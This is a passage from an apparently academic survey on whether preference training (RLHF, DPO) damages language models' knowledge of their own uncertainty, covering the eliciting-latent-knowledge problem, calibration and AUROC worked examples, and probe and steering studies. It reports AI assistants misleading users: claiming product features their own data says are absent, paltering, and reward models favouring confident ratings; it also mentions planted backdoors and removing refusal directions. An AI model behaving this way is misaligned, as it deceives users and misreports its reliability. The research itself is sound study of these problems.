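Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a more general version of this problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each action it might take. To predict well, it has to work out what will really happen in the vault, including whether a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. The developers add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on videos that people can judge correctly.

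The developers hope for a direct translator, a reporter that puts what the AI has inferred about the room into human terms. They could instead get a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. On training videos that people have labelled correctly, the two give the same answers and score equally well. If people mislabel some of the videos, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. The two reporters' answers also differ when a theft fools the viewer.

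Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to straightforward facts about the outside world and exclude claims about the AI itself. Extending it to self-reports makes it harder because people can't label some of the answers with confidence. They can usually tell what happened in a simple video, and they can check the answer to "Were you right about that?", but they have no cases they can confidently label for "Is anything in you like discomfort?" A human simulator would answer that question with whatever raters expect an assistant to say about itself, and it would earn the highest possible reward if those expectations supplied all the labels.

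It is an open question whether training would produce a reporter that translates what the AI knows or one that simulates what a rater expects. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the AI already has the information. But a language model is pretrained to predict what people write, so simulating a rater's expectations may be easy for it.

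One proposed remedy is to take labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A human operator tampers with the camera in a way that would fool other people, then labels the video correctly. For self-reports, the nearest equivalent is an experimenter who sets the model's internal state. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter might simulate an extremely thorough viewer, who checks for every trick an operator could think of. Such a reporter would pass the training and still miss tricks that no person understands. Similarly, a model trained on states that experimenters planted could learn to detect signs of planting, yet be unable to report accurately on states that arise by themselves.

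Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers depend on the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among answers that a human would find believable. Its answers change whenever the state changes, but they don't describe the state. A causal link from state to report is therefore not enough. The report must also match the state, as Lindsey's grounding criterion requires.

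Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on whether the sun was out. An agent that gives its honest best guess and one that gives whatever evaluators would rate as true can both do perfectly in training. The proof doesn't show that honest agents are unlikely, and it doesn't rule out strategies that use information from inside the model.

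### The state remains but the report changes

If preference training changes what a model says about itself, at least six mechanisms could be responsible, and several could operate at once. In two of them, the model keeps its internal signal but uses it differently.

One is a shifted response criterion. The model has some internal evidence that it is unsure, and it hedges when this evidence passes a threshold. Raters reward confidence, so training raises the threshold, while the evidence stays the same. The constant bonus in the hedging example works in this way. To measure the shift, count a hedge on a hard question as a hit and a hedge on an easy one as a false alarm. With z as the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, signal detection theory gives

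d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In the example, the criterion c rises from 0.16 to 1.27. Sensitivity, d′, falls from 1.37 to 1.14 even though the odds ratio is unchanged. The fall is an artefact, because d′ is calculated on the assumption that the evidence is normally distributed, whereas the reward shifts the log-odds by a constant, which fits a slightly different curve. An experimenter who relied on d′ alone could mistake the fall for a loss of self-knowledge.

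A safer test is to rank the questions by the model's probability of hedging and check whether the hard ones still come above the easy ones. A pure criterion shift leaves this ranking intact and, as *Represented but misread* points out, can't reverse it. If only the criterion has shifted, telling the model that caution is welcome should also bring back many of the old hedges. Preference training complicates the test because it changes the answers as well as the hedges. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found a similar problem with temperature, which changed both sensitivity and criterion because it altered the answers that the model was judging. Experimenters can reduce the problem by comparing checkpoints on questions that both get right or both get wrong.

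The other possibility is that training stops the model's reports from depending on its internal states. Suppose the fine-tuning examples and the raters both favour the reply "As an AI, I have no inner states to report". Training could then strengthen a late component of the network that produces this denial whenever a question mentions inner states. Earlier layers would still register those states, and other computations might still use them.

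A probe could then read the state, but the model would be equally likely to say "yes" whether the state was present or absent. Under a very high threshold, the probability of "yes" would be tiny but slightly higher when the state was present. Disabling the blocking component should make the reports more accurate, with "yes" becoming more common mainly when the state is present. If "yes" became equally common in both cases, the intervention would only have made the model more agreeable. Macar and colleagues report evidence of such a partial block in Gemma 3, linked to its training to refuse requests.

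### The signal itself changes

Preference training could also remove an internal signal. If the reward doesn't depend on the model's state, it does nothing to preserve the model's record of that state, and later training can reuse the weights that produce the record for something else. The KL penalty protects the record only indirectly, because it keeps the model's outputs close to its old ones and doesn't measure changes in its activations.

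The objective acts directly on some signals, such as a model's probabilities for rival answers, which are one record of its uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one date for a battle 60% and another 40%, and the reward is half a point higher for the first. With β = 0.5, the optimum gives the first date about 80%. The model has gained information if the raters checked a history book, but if they simply found that date more familiar, it has become more certain for no good reason.

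To test whether a signal is gone, researchers should train new probes at every layer of the new checkpoint. If it is gone, these probes should fail where similar probes succeeded on the old checkpoint. Reusing the old probe isn't enough, because the signal could have moved to another direction. Encouraging the model to report the signal, or disabling components that might block the report, should also fail to restore accuracy. Copying activations from the old checkpoint into the new one might restore accuracy if the rest of the path from signal to report still works.

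A failed probe is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has no internal trace of its mistakes. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. It did no better than chance on the errors that their RLHF had made more convincing. The probe may have learned to recognise that kind of planted flaw, and so missed any internal trace of the RLHF model's mistakes.

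Training could also do the opposite and build new monitoring. If raters had an answer key for the quiz on which the four imaginary models each get 700 of 1,000 questions right, they could award 1 point for an unhedged right answer, −1 for an unhedged wrong answer and 0 for any hedged answer. The self-monitor would score 640, the blusterer and the silent tracker 400 each, and the polite hedger 280. This reward favours any change to the weights that makes the model hedge its wrong answers rather than its right ones.

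Training could teach the model to report an internal signal it already had about its own state, which adds no self-knowledge, or it could build a signal that the starting model lacked. Evidence for a new signal would be reports that become more sensitive to that state even on topics absent from training, together with an internal signal that probes find in the trained model but not in the starting model. The starting model should also fail to report its state accurately when its prompt includes worked examples, since a base model may do badly only because it doesn't understand the task. If reports improve only on the trained topics, the model may have learned which subjects are risky.

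DPO on other models' answers doesn't obviously create this incentive, so it is surprising that Macar and colleagues trace a form of self-monitoring to the DPO stage.

### The report comes from somewhere else

A model's self-description can become outdated when its behaviour changes. For example, a model trained to call itself cautious might go on doing so after later training has made its advice reckless. This could happen if none of the later training prompts ask how cautious it is, since the training may then do nothing to correct the self-description.

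In this case, the model's reports should fit its behaviour at an earlier checkpoint better than its present behaviour, and the errors should be largest where its behaviour changed most. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar delay, in which faithful self-reports emerge sharply, but long after the model is able to make the decisions they describe. If the reports do catch up, that doesn't prove monitoring. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning updates a stored fact about the model's preferences, which the model then retrieves when asked.

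Finally, the reports may describe the assistant persona instead of the system that produces it. A question addressed to "you" prompts the model to work out what the persona would say. The answer can still be true, as with GPT-4o's statement that it is GPT-4o. Unlike an outdated description, a description of the persona may not have matched the model's behaviour at any checkpoint.

To test whether a model's reports describe only its persona, researchers can change the persona while keeping the relevant internal state fixed, then change the state while keeping the persona fixed. If the reports describe only the persona, they should change in the first case and stay the same in the second. A different model that has read a description of the character should also give much the same reports. But a report can depend on both the persona and the state. The model may use a real internal signal when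 it plays a character who is frank about being unsure, but not when it plays a boastful one. A change in its reports when the persona changes therefore doesn't rule out self-knowledge.

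## Confidence before and after preference training

A popular account of RLHF holds that it leaves a model's self-knowledge intact and only makes its answers sound more confident. Confidence scores are the natural way to test this, because they can be compared with how often the answers are correct. But the best-known results concern calibration, which can become much worse even when a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones as well as they did before training.

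Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. They can read the probability the model gives to a token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. They can ask the same question many times and count how many answers agree. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a number or in words such as "probably". Only stated confidence is a self-report. Preference training might change stated confidence without changing token probabilities, or the reverse, so a result for one measure may not hold for another.

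### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers two groups of 100 questions and gets 90 right in the first and 50 in the second. Before preference training, it states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer in the first group and 0.5 for every answer in the second. After training, it gives the same answers but states 0.99 and 0.85.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

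Σ (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − share of its answers that are right|

Before training, both gaps are zero. Afterwards they are 0.09 and 0.35, so the calibration error is 0.22.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's 140 right and 60 wrong answers form 8,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 4,500 of them, and 3,400 are ties, so the AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74. Training doesn't change the AUROC because it doesn't change which answers have higher confidence.

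| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Brier score (mean squared gap between confidence and outcome) | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Share right among answers with confidence of at least 0.8 | 90% | 70% |

The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so a rise in the score isn't enough to tell which of them got worse. The last row shows the harm to a user who accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. She accepted 100 answers before training and accepts all 200 afterwards. If she raised her threshold to 0.9, she would accept only the same 100 answers as before.

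A model can also be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. A model that gave a confidence of 0.7 for all 200 answers, 140 of them correct, would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning for calibrated confidence improved calibration but lowered AUROC.

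The signal detection measures d′ and c can be calculated once a confidence score is turned into a yes-or-no report. Suppose a confidence of at least 0.8 counts as "I'm sure". Before training, the model is sure of 64% of its right answers (hits) and 17% of its wrong ones (false alarms), so d′ is 1.33 and c is 0.30. After training, both rates are 100% and d′ is undefined. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 restores the old figures. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) avoids relying on a single cut-off by plotting how often a model says yes against a score for the strength of the evidence. The slope of the curve takes the place of d′, and the point where the curve crosses from mostly no to mostly yes takes the place of c.

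Training also changes the answers, so AUROC can fall even if the model's monitoring is no worse. For example, the model may learn to correct the mistakes it was least sure about, which leaves the confident ones. Psychologists adjust for task difficulty with meta-d′, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) applies to language models. Meta-d′ is the d′ that the confidence ratings would imply if an ideal observer had produced them. Dividing it by the actual d′ of the answers gives metacognitive efficiency. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* proposes a similar comparison, in which a shortfall would mean that the model uses the evidence less well in its confidence ratings than in its answers.

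### What a change of temperature can repair

Temperature scaling is a standard repair for poor calibration. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

A T above 1 evens out the probabilities without changing which option is most likely. If we treat each confidence in the 200-answer example as the probability of being right, and the remainder as the probability of being wrong, the best temperature is about 2.1. It lowers 0.99 to 0.90, but 0.85 only to 0.70, because under this formula a probability above 0.5 can approach 0.5 but never reach it. The calibration error therefore falls only to 0.10. A single temperature can fully undo training that sharpened every probability by the same power, but not training that also added a constant push towards confidence.

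*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) mainly studied pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave their answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Calibration was much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". The researchers also showed models their own answers, asked whether they were true, and measured the probability of "True". This probability separated right answers from wrong ones, but without worked examples in the prompt it was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right from wrong answers, measured by AUROC. A change of prompt can therefore improve calibration without giving a model much new information about its mistakes,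 so it is plausible that training could worsen calibration without removing much of the information the model already has.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to a 52-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on school maths problems. The model had not been through RLHF, so it had usable information about its limits without preference training, although some of that information may have come from the fine-tuning.

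The paper describes its test of RLHF as a quick experiment. It took an assistant trained from the same base models to be helpful and harmless, and found that its multiple-choice probabilities were badly calibrated. Setting T to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. If the base model's probabilities were right, RLHF had in effect raised them to the power 2.5 and renormalised them, turning a 60–40 split into 73–27. In the formula for the exact optimum, this happens when the reward gap between two options is 1.5β times the logarithm of the ratio of their original probabilities. The reward would then be higher for the option the model already rated more likely, and would add no new information.

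Kadavath and colleagues measured only calibration for this assistant and did not compare its AUROC with the base model's. Some discrimination must have survived, since options with higher probabilities were right more often after the repair. But even uniform sharpening can change AUROC when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two options on one question, and on another gives 40% to one option and 20% to each of three others. It is more confident about the first question. Sharpening by a power of 2.5 leaves its top probability on the first question at 50% but raises the one on the second to 65%, so it becomes more confident about the second.

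OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report made the loss of calibration widely known by plotting the model's calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. A calibration plot shows how often answers at each confidence level are right. Readers can't judge discrimination from it unless it also shows how many answers fall at each level.

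Later work suggests that a single temperature is often not enough. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that the size of the shift after RLHF varies, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. They report 10–50% better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base Llama 2 model with the chat version, which was trained with RLHF. The base model was already well calibrated on a single wording of a question, while more of the chat model's uncertainty came from differences between paraphrases. Rescaling every probability in the same way won't correct confidence that shifts with the wording alone. Both results concern calibration, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

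There is also no obvious component inside the network that post-training adjusts to change confidence the way a temperature setting would. The best candidates are entropy neurons, which scale all the output scores up or down together while barely favouring any particular token. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

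### Counting answers that mean the same

Letter probabilities don't work for open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on factual questions and maths problems, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Chat models were often poorly calibrated, and usually overconfident.

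Nakkiran and colleagues explain base models' calibration through the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by giving its most likely answer less probability whenever its confidence is 70%, and it should learn to do this during pretraining if the adjustment is easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the model needs some estimate, before it writes the first word, of how often it would give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this idea by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of five Qwen base models' answers to school maths problems. Calibration was best where the add-on's predictions were most accurate.

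On this account, good calibration requires the model to estimate the answer it is about to give, which is a kind of self-knowledge. RLHF and DPO replace the pretraining loss with losses that don't push the model to keep its confidence in line with its accuracy. The theory doesn't imply that the model loses the ability to make this estimate, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model can still be calibrated after preference training.

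The paper's abstract attributes the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, but its stage-by-stage comparison uses DPO. In the one model family compared, built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, while the version further trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. This is better evidence than a comparison of a base model with a finished assistant because it isolates the last training stage, but it again measures only calibration.

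Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on maths, even in base models. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples, so they were underconfident. Comparing a base model that answers at once with an assistant that reasons first therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning.

A 2025 paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, cited by Nakkiran and colleagues, found that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are miscalibrated but still predict which answers are correct. This rules out a complete loss of discrimination but not a partial one, because a model's probabilities would still predict correctness if their AUROC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.70.

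### Asking for a number

Since token probabilities are unreliable after RLHF, researchers tried asking assistants how confident they were. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared five assistants' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The figures below are for TriviaQA, where the model gave one answer and a probability that it was correct.

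| Assistant | Calibration error, sampled | Calibration error, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Tian and colleagues warn that calibration error doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they also report selective accuracy. They accept answers from most to least confident and measure the area under the curve of accuracy against the share accepted. Stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled confidence in all five assistants, but its selective accuracy was lower in three of them. For Llama 2, stated confidence had half the calibration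 error of sampled confidence, but its selective accuracy was 0.793 compared with 0.865. Some of this gap may come from the answers themselves, because the sampling method uses the most common of ten answers, which is more likely to be right than a single one.

Changing the prompt could also improve calibration greatly without making the model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as with Kadavath and colleagues' worked examples. When ChatGPT had to give four guesses with a probability for each, its calibration error on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065, but its selective accuracy rose only from 0.744 to 0.763.

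These figures describe assistants after training, so they can't show what RLHF changed. Tian and colleagues make one before-and-after comparison, using the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Both calibration and selective accuracy were generally worse after RLHF. This doesn't fit the popular account well, although selective accuracy also falls when a model simply gets more answers wrong.

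*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of stated confidence. The researchers had models answer multiple-choice questions testing common sense, then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models used a wide range of ratings after SFT alone, but the ratings clustered near the top after DPO or after RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves and tested them on six question sets. Standard PPO generally raised accuracy, but it worsened both calibration error and AUROC.

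They looked for the cause in the reward model. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from an existing benchmark and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave the higher score to the copy with the higher number, even when people had rejected that answer. When the chosen answer had a low number and the rejected answer a high one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before.

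This bias can't be the whole explanation. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so raters are unlikely to have taught the reward model to favour high numbers. It may have learned to favour assured answers in general, or high scores of any kind. Their standard PPO run also didn't include prompts that asked for a rating, so the models' higher ratings must have spread from training on ordinary answers. A preference for assertive wording could produce them. The reward model's response to the numbers is therefore better evidence of a general bias than of exactly how the ratings rose.

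Changing the reward gives better evidence. Leng and colleagues trained the reward model to favour high confidence ratings on chosen answers and low ones on rejected answers. The resulting assistants had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than those trained with standard PPO, with similar or better accuracy.

The fall in AUROC after standard PPO looks like lost self-knowledge, but a coarse rating scale could also cause it. Suppose that, for the 200 answers above, the model rates everything in the first group 10, and in the second group rates 80 answers 10 and 20 answers 9. Within the second group, right and wrong answers are equally likely to get the 9. AUROC drops from 0.74 to 0.55 because most pairs are now ties. But the model's probability of saying "9" is 0% for answers in the first group and 20% for those in the second, and ranking the answers by that probability brings AUROC back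 to 0.74. To rule out a coarse scale as the cause, researchers need the probabilities of all the possible ratings, not just the rating the model gave.

Some overconfidence depends on who appears to be speaking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The model's knowledge of the subject is presumably the same in both cases, so at least this part of its confidence depends on the conversational setting.

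### Claims that part from beliefs

A model can also contradict information that it plainly has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this with a shopping assistant. A user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of features, which for the cheapest product lists the feature as present or absent, or leaves it out. A second language model judged whether the assistant claimed that the product had the feature. For Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, the results were:

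| What the assistant's table shows | Claims the feature, before RLHF | Claims the feature, after RLHF | Odds of the claim multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6 |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21 |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16 |

The association between the table and the claim, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of commitment to reporting the truth rather than confusion about what is true.

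The paper doesn't include a signal detection analysis, but its claim rates allow one. If we count a claim as a hit when the feature is present and a false alarm when it is absent, c moves from 0.02 to −1.24, a very large shift towards saying yes. But d′ also falls, from 2.34 to 1.55. A constant bonus for positive claims on every prompt should multiply their odds by about the same factor in each row. The odds grew much more where the claim was false or unsupported, and the odds ratio between the "present" and "absent" rows fell from 52 to 21. Averaging over products with different starting odds could explain some of this. Still, the claims became more positive overall and also seem to depend less on the table than before.

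To compare claims with beliefs, Liang and colleagues put the same matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and used the probability of its first token as the belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between the belief and the claim|

where the claim counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is near 0 for a sincere model and also for a systematic liar, since a liar's claims still track its beliefs. It is near 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated. After RLHF it rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355.

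The index doesn't distinguish indifference to truth from a strong bias towards yes. For example, a model might give 50 products a 90% chance of having a feature and another 50 a 10% chance. If it claims the feature for exactly the first 50, the index is 0. If it then adds false claims for 40 of the other 50, the index rises to 0.67, even though its beliefs haven't changed and it still denies the feature only for products it believes lack it.

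The evidence that the model's beliefs survived RLHF is weaker than the evidence that its claims changed. The gap between the two would also grow if both had become less accurate but the claims had worsened faster. The multiple-choice probabilities come from the same trained model, so RLHF could have distorted them too. The test provides better evidence of a loss of control, since the model often asserts the opposite of a relevant fact in its prompt. But because that fact is about a product, the experiment measures honesty about available information more directly than it measures the model's knowledge of its own reliability.

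Counting false claims also misses some of the harm. Liang and colleagues found 57.8% more paltering after RLHF. Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. Paltering also harmed the quality of users' decisions almost twice as much as it did before RLHF. These categories are hard to apply, and people agreed only slightly on them, although the labelling model matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases. The increases were much smaller, at 8–10%, on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

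### What "perhaps" tells a reader

Assistants usually express doubt in words. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it used the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency across 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely other sampled answers contradicted that sentence. For each phrase, they then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used the phrase.

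The averages for different phrases were close together and varied between datasets. Most models still kept the phrases in roughly the same order. For Qwen3-32B, for example, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88. But much of that consistency came from sentences without any hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation fell to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a much more dependable signal than which hedge it contains.

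Liu and Cohan measured how well phrases distinguish levels of sampled confidence, but not how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) measures the latter. Averaged over five models, token probabilities and agreement among samples both had a higher AUROC on every dataset than the confidence expressed in the wording. Someone who can sample a model repeatedly can therefore learn more about its likely errors than someone who only reads its hedges. Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so it is unclear whether the training created this gap or failed to close it.

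### Whether the knowledge stays intact

The popular account depends on discrimination surviving preference training, which is the part of it with the fewest measurements. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports AUROC for one model before and after different kinds of further training. AUROC was 0.806 for the starting model, 0.809 after reinforcement learning and 0.785 after DPO. Calibration error fell after both, but only because the models had become more accurate. Further SFT on the model's own correct solutions raised AUROC to 0.879. These results suggest that reinforcement learning need not damage discrimination, and that DPO's effect can be small. They don't settle the question for RLHF, because reinforcement learning that makes answers more accurate may affect confidence differently from training against a reward model that favours confident-sounding answers.

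By contrast, Leng and colleagues found a lower AUROC after PPO, and Tian and colleagues found lower selective accuracy for Llama. Rounding to a few high ratings could explain the first result but not the second, which uses token probabilities. A change in which questions the models get right could contribute to both.

Preference training can also directly change the probabilities a model gives to alternative answers, which are one measure of its uncertainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes an explanation by Xiao and colleagues called preference collapse, in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and the model neglects alternatives that might be correct. If an alternative's probability becomes small enough, it may not appear even in fifty samples.

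Preference training often makes models overconfident, but much of their information about their own errors survives, and a better prompt or a rescaled probability can recover much of the lost calibration. The evidence doesn't support the popular claim that this information survives intact. Studies that measured discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) before and after preference training found anything from no change to a clear decline. These studies all judge the model by its outputs, so they could miss a signal that is still present in the activations but no longer affects the answer.

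## Comparing a model's internals across training stages

Researchers test whether a signal survives post-training by reading the same property from the internals of a base model and its post-trained version. They can use the same tools on both because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a direction that represents truth in the base model may still represent it afterwards. There is no such reason to expect models trained separately from scratch to share directions.

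### Moving a probe between checkpoints

Researchers train a probe on the base model's activations and apply it unchanged to the post-trained model. For comparison, they train a fresh probe on the post-trained model. They then add the probe's direction to the activations, or remove it, and check whether the output changes.

If the old probe fails, the information may only have moved. Suppose an activation had two numbers and the base model stored its uncertainty u in the first, as (u, 0). If post-training moved u to the second, as (0, u), the old probe would output zero for every question and have an AUROC of 0.5. A new probe trained on the new activations would recover u perfectly. The model would have lost nothing, provided that its later layers now read the second number.

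| Old probe on the post-trained model | Fresh probe | Removing the fresh probe's direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Changes the output | The signal is where it was, and the model uses it |
| Fails | Works | Changes the output | The signal has moved, and the model uses it |
| Works or fails | Works | Changes nothing | The signal is readable, but the model may not use it |
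| Fails | Fails | Not applicable | The signal is gone, or has taken a form the probe can't read |

Adding a direction gives weaker evidence that the model uses it than removing it does. A large enough addition can change the output even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

### Truth carries over better than refusal

Du and colleagues, who ruled out entropy neurons as the cause of changed confidence, applied this design to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find a direction for truth, they gave each model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and subtracted its average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. They used this direction as a probe, building it from five sets of statements and testing it on a sixth.

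A probe built from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the finished assistant, correctly classified 94.7% of the statements about cities as true or false. A probe built from the base model's activations got 95.9% right when applied to the assistant. Across the six subjects, the base model's probe ranged from 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the assistant's own to 3.8 points more accurate. The base model's direction was also about as good as the assistant's own at flipping the assistant's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

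Du and colleagues also copied activations between checkpoints to test whether facts carried over. Copying from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying back often failed. Post-training apparently left the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model can't use. Copying activations from an earlier checkpoint to restore a report that the later model no longer gives would therefore go in the direction that tends to work.

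A direction for truth separates true statements about Paris from false ones, but this isn't yet self-knowledge. To monitor itself, a model needs information about whether it is likely to get an answer right, and it could lose that information while keeping the direction for truth.

Refusal gave a different result. The researchers found a refusal direction in each checkpoint by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removed or added each direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

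| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| An SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. However, even in the base model, the base model's direction is better at causing refusals than preventing them. Adding it raises refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but removing it lowers refusals of harmful ones only from 21% to 17%. If removing it doesn't stop the Instruct model from refusing, that may therefore be partly because of the direction itself, as well as what post-training changed. The base direction still had large effects in some post-trained models. Adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, and removing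 it from a small Qwen chat model cut refusals of harmful ones from 85% to 13%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training. Other researchers made the SFT version of Llama from the same base model using the Tülu 3 data, so it is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. The study also didn't look for a direction for confidence, so whether one would carry over is unknown.

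### Whether the name is familiar

The refusals in that experiment concern harmful requests. A model that declines because it doesn't know the answer needs some information about its own limits. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of that information using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to properties people can recognise.

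The researchers asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using autoencoders trained on the base model, the researchers found one direction that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown names, across all four categories. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the first direction and "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

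They then asked Gemma 2 2B's chat version 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made it refuse nearly every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. Strengthening the known-name direction made the model invent facts about a made-up player it would otherwise have refused to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

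The base model therefore already had information about which names it could recall facts for, and post-training made that information control whether the chat model answers. This resembles the silent tracker becoming the self-monitor, among the four imaginary models. The change may not have come from RLHF, because Gemma's developers deliberately included examples of refusals in their fine-tuning data, and Ferrando and colleagues compared only the base model with the finished chat model, not the stages in between.

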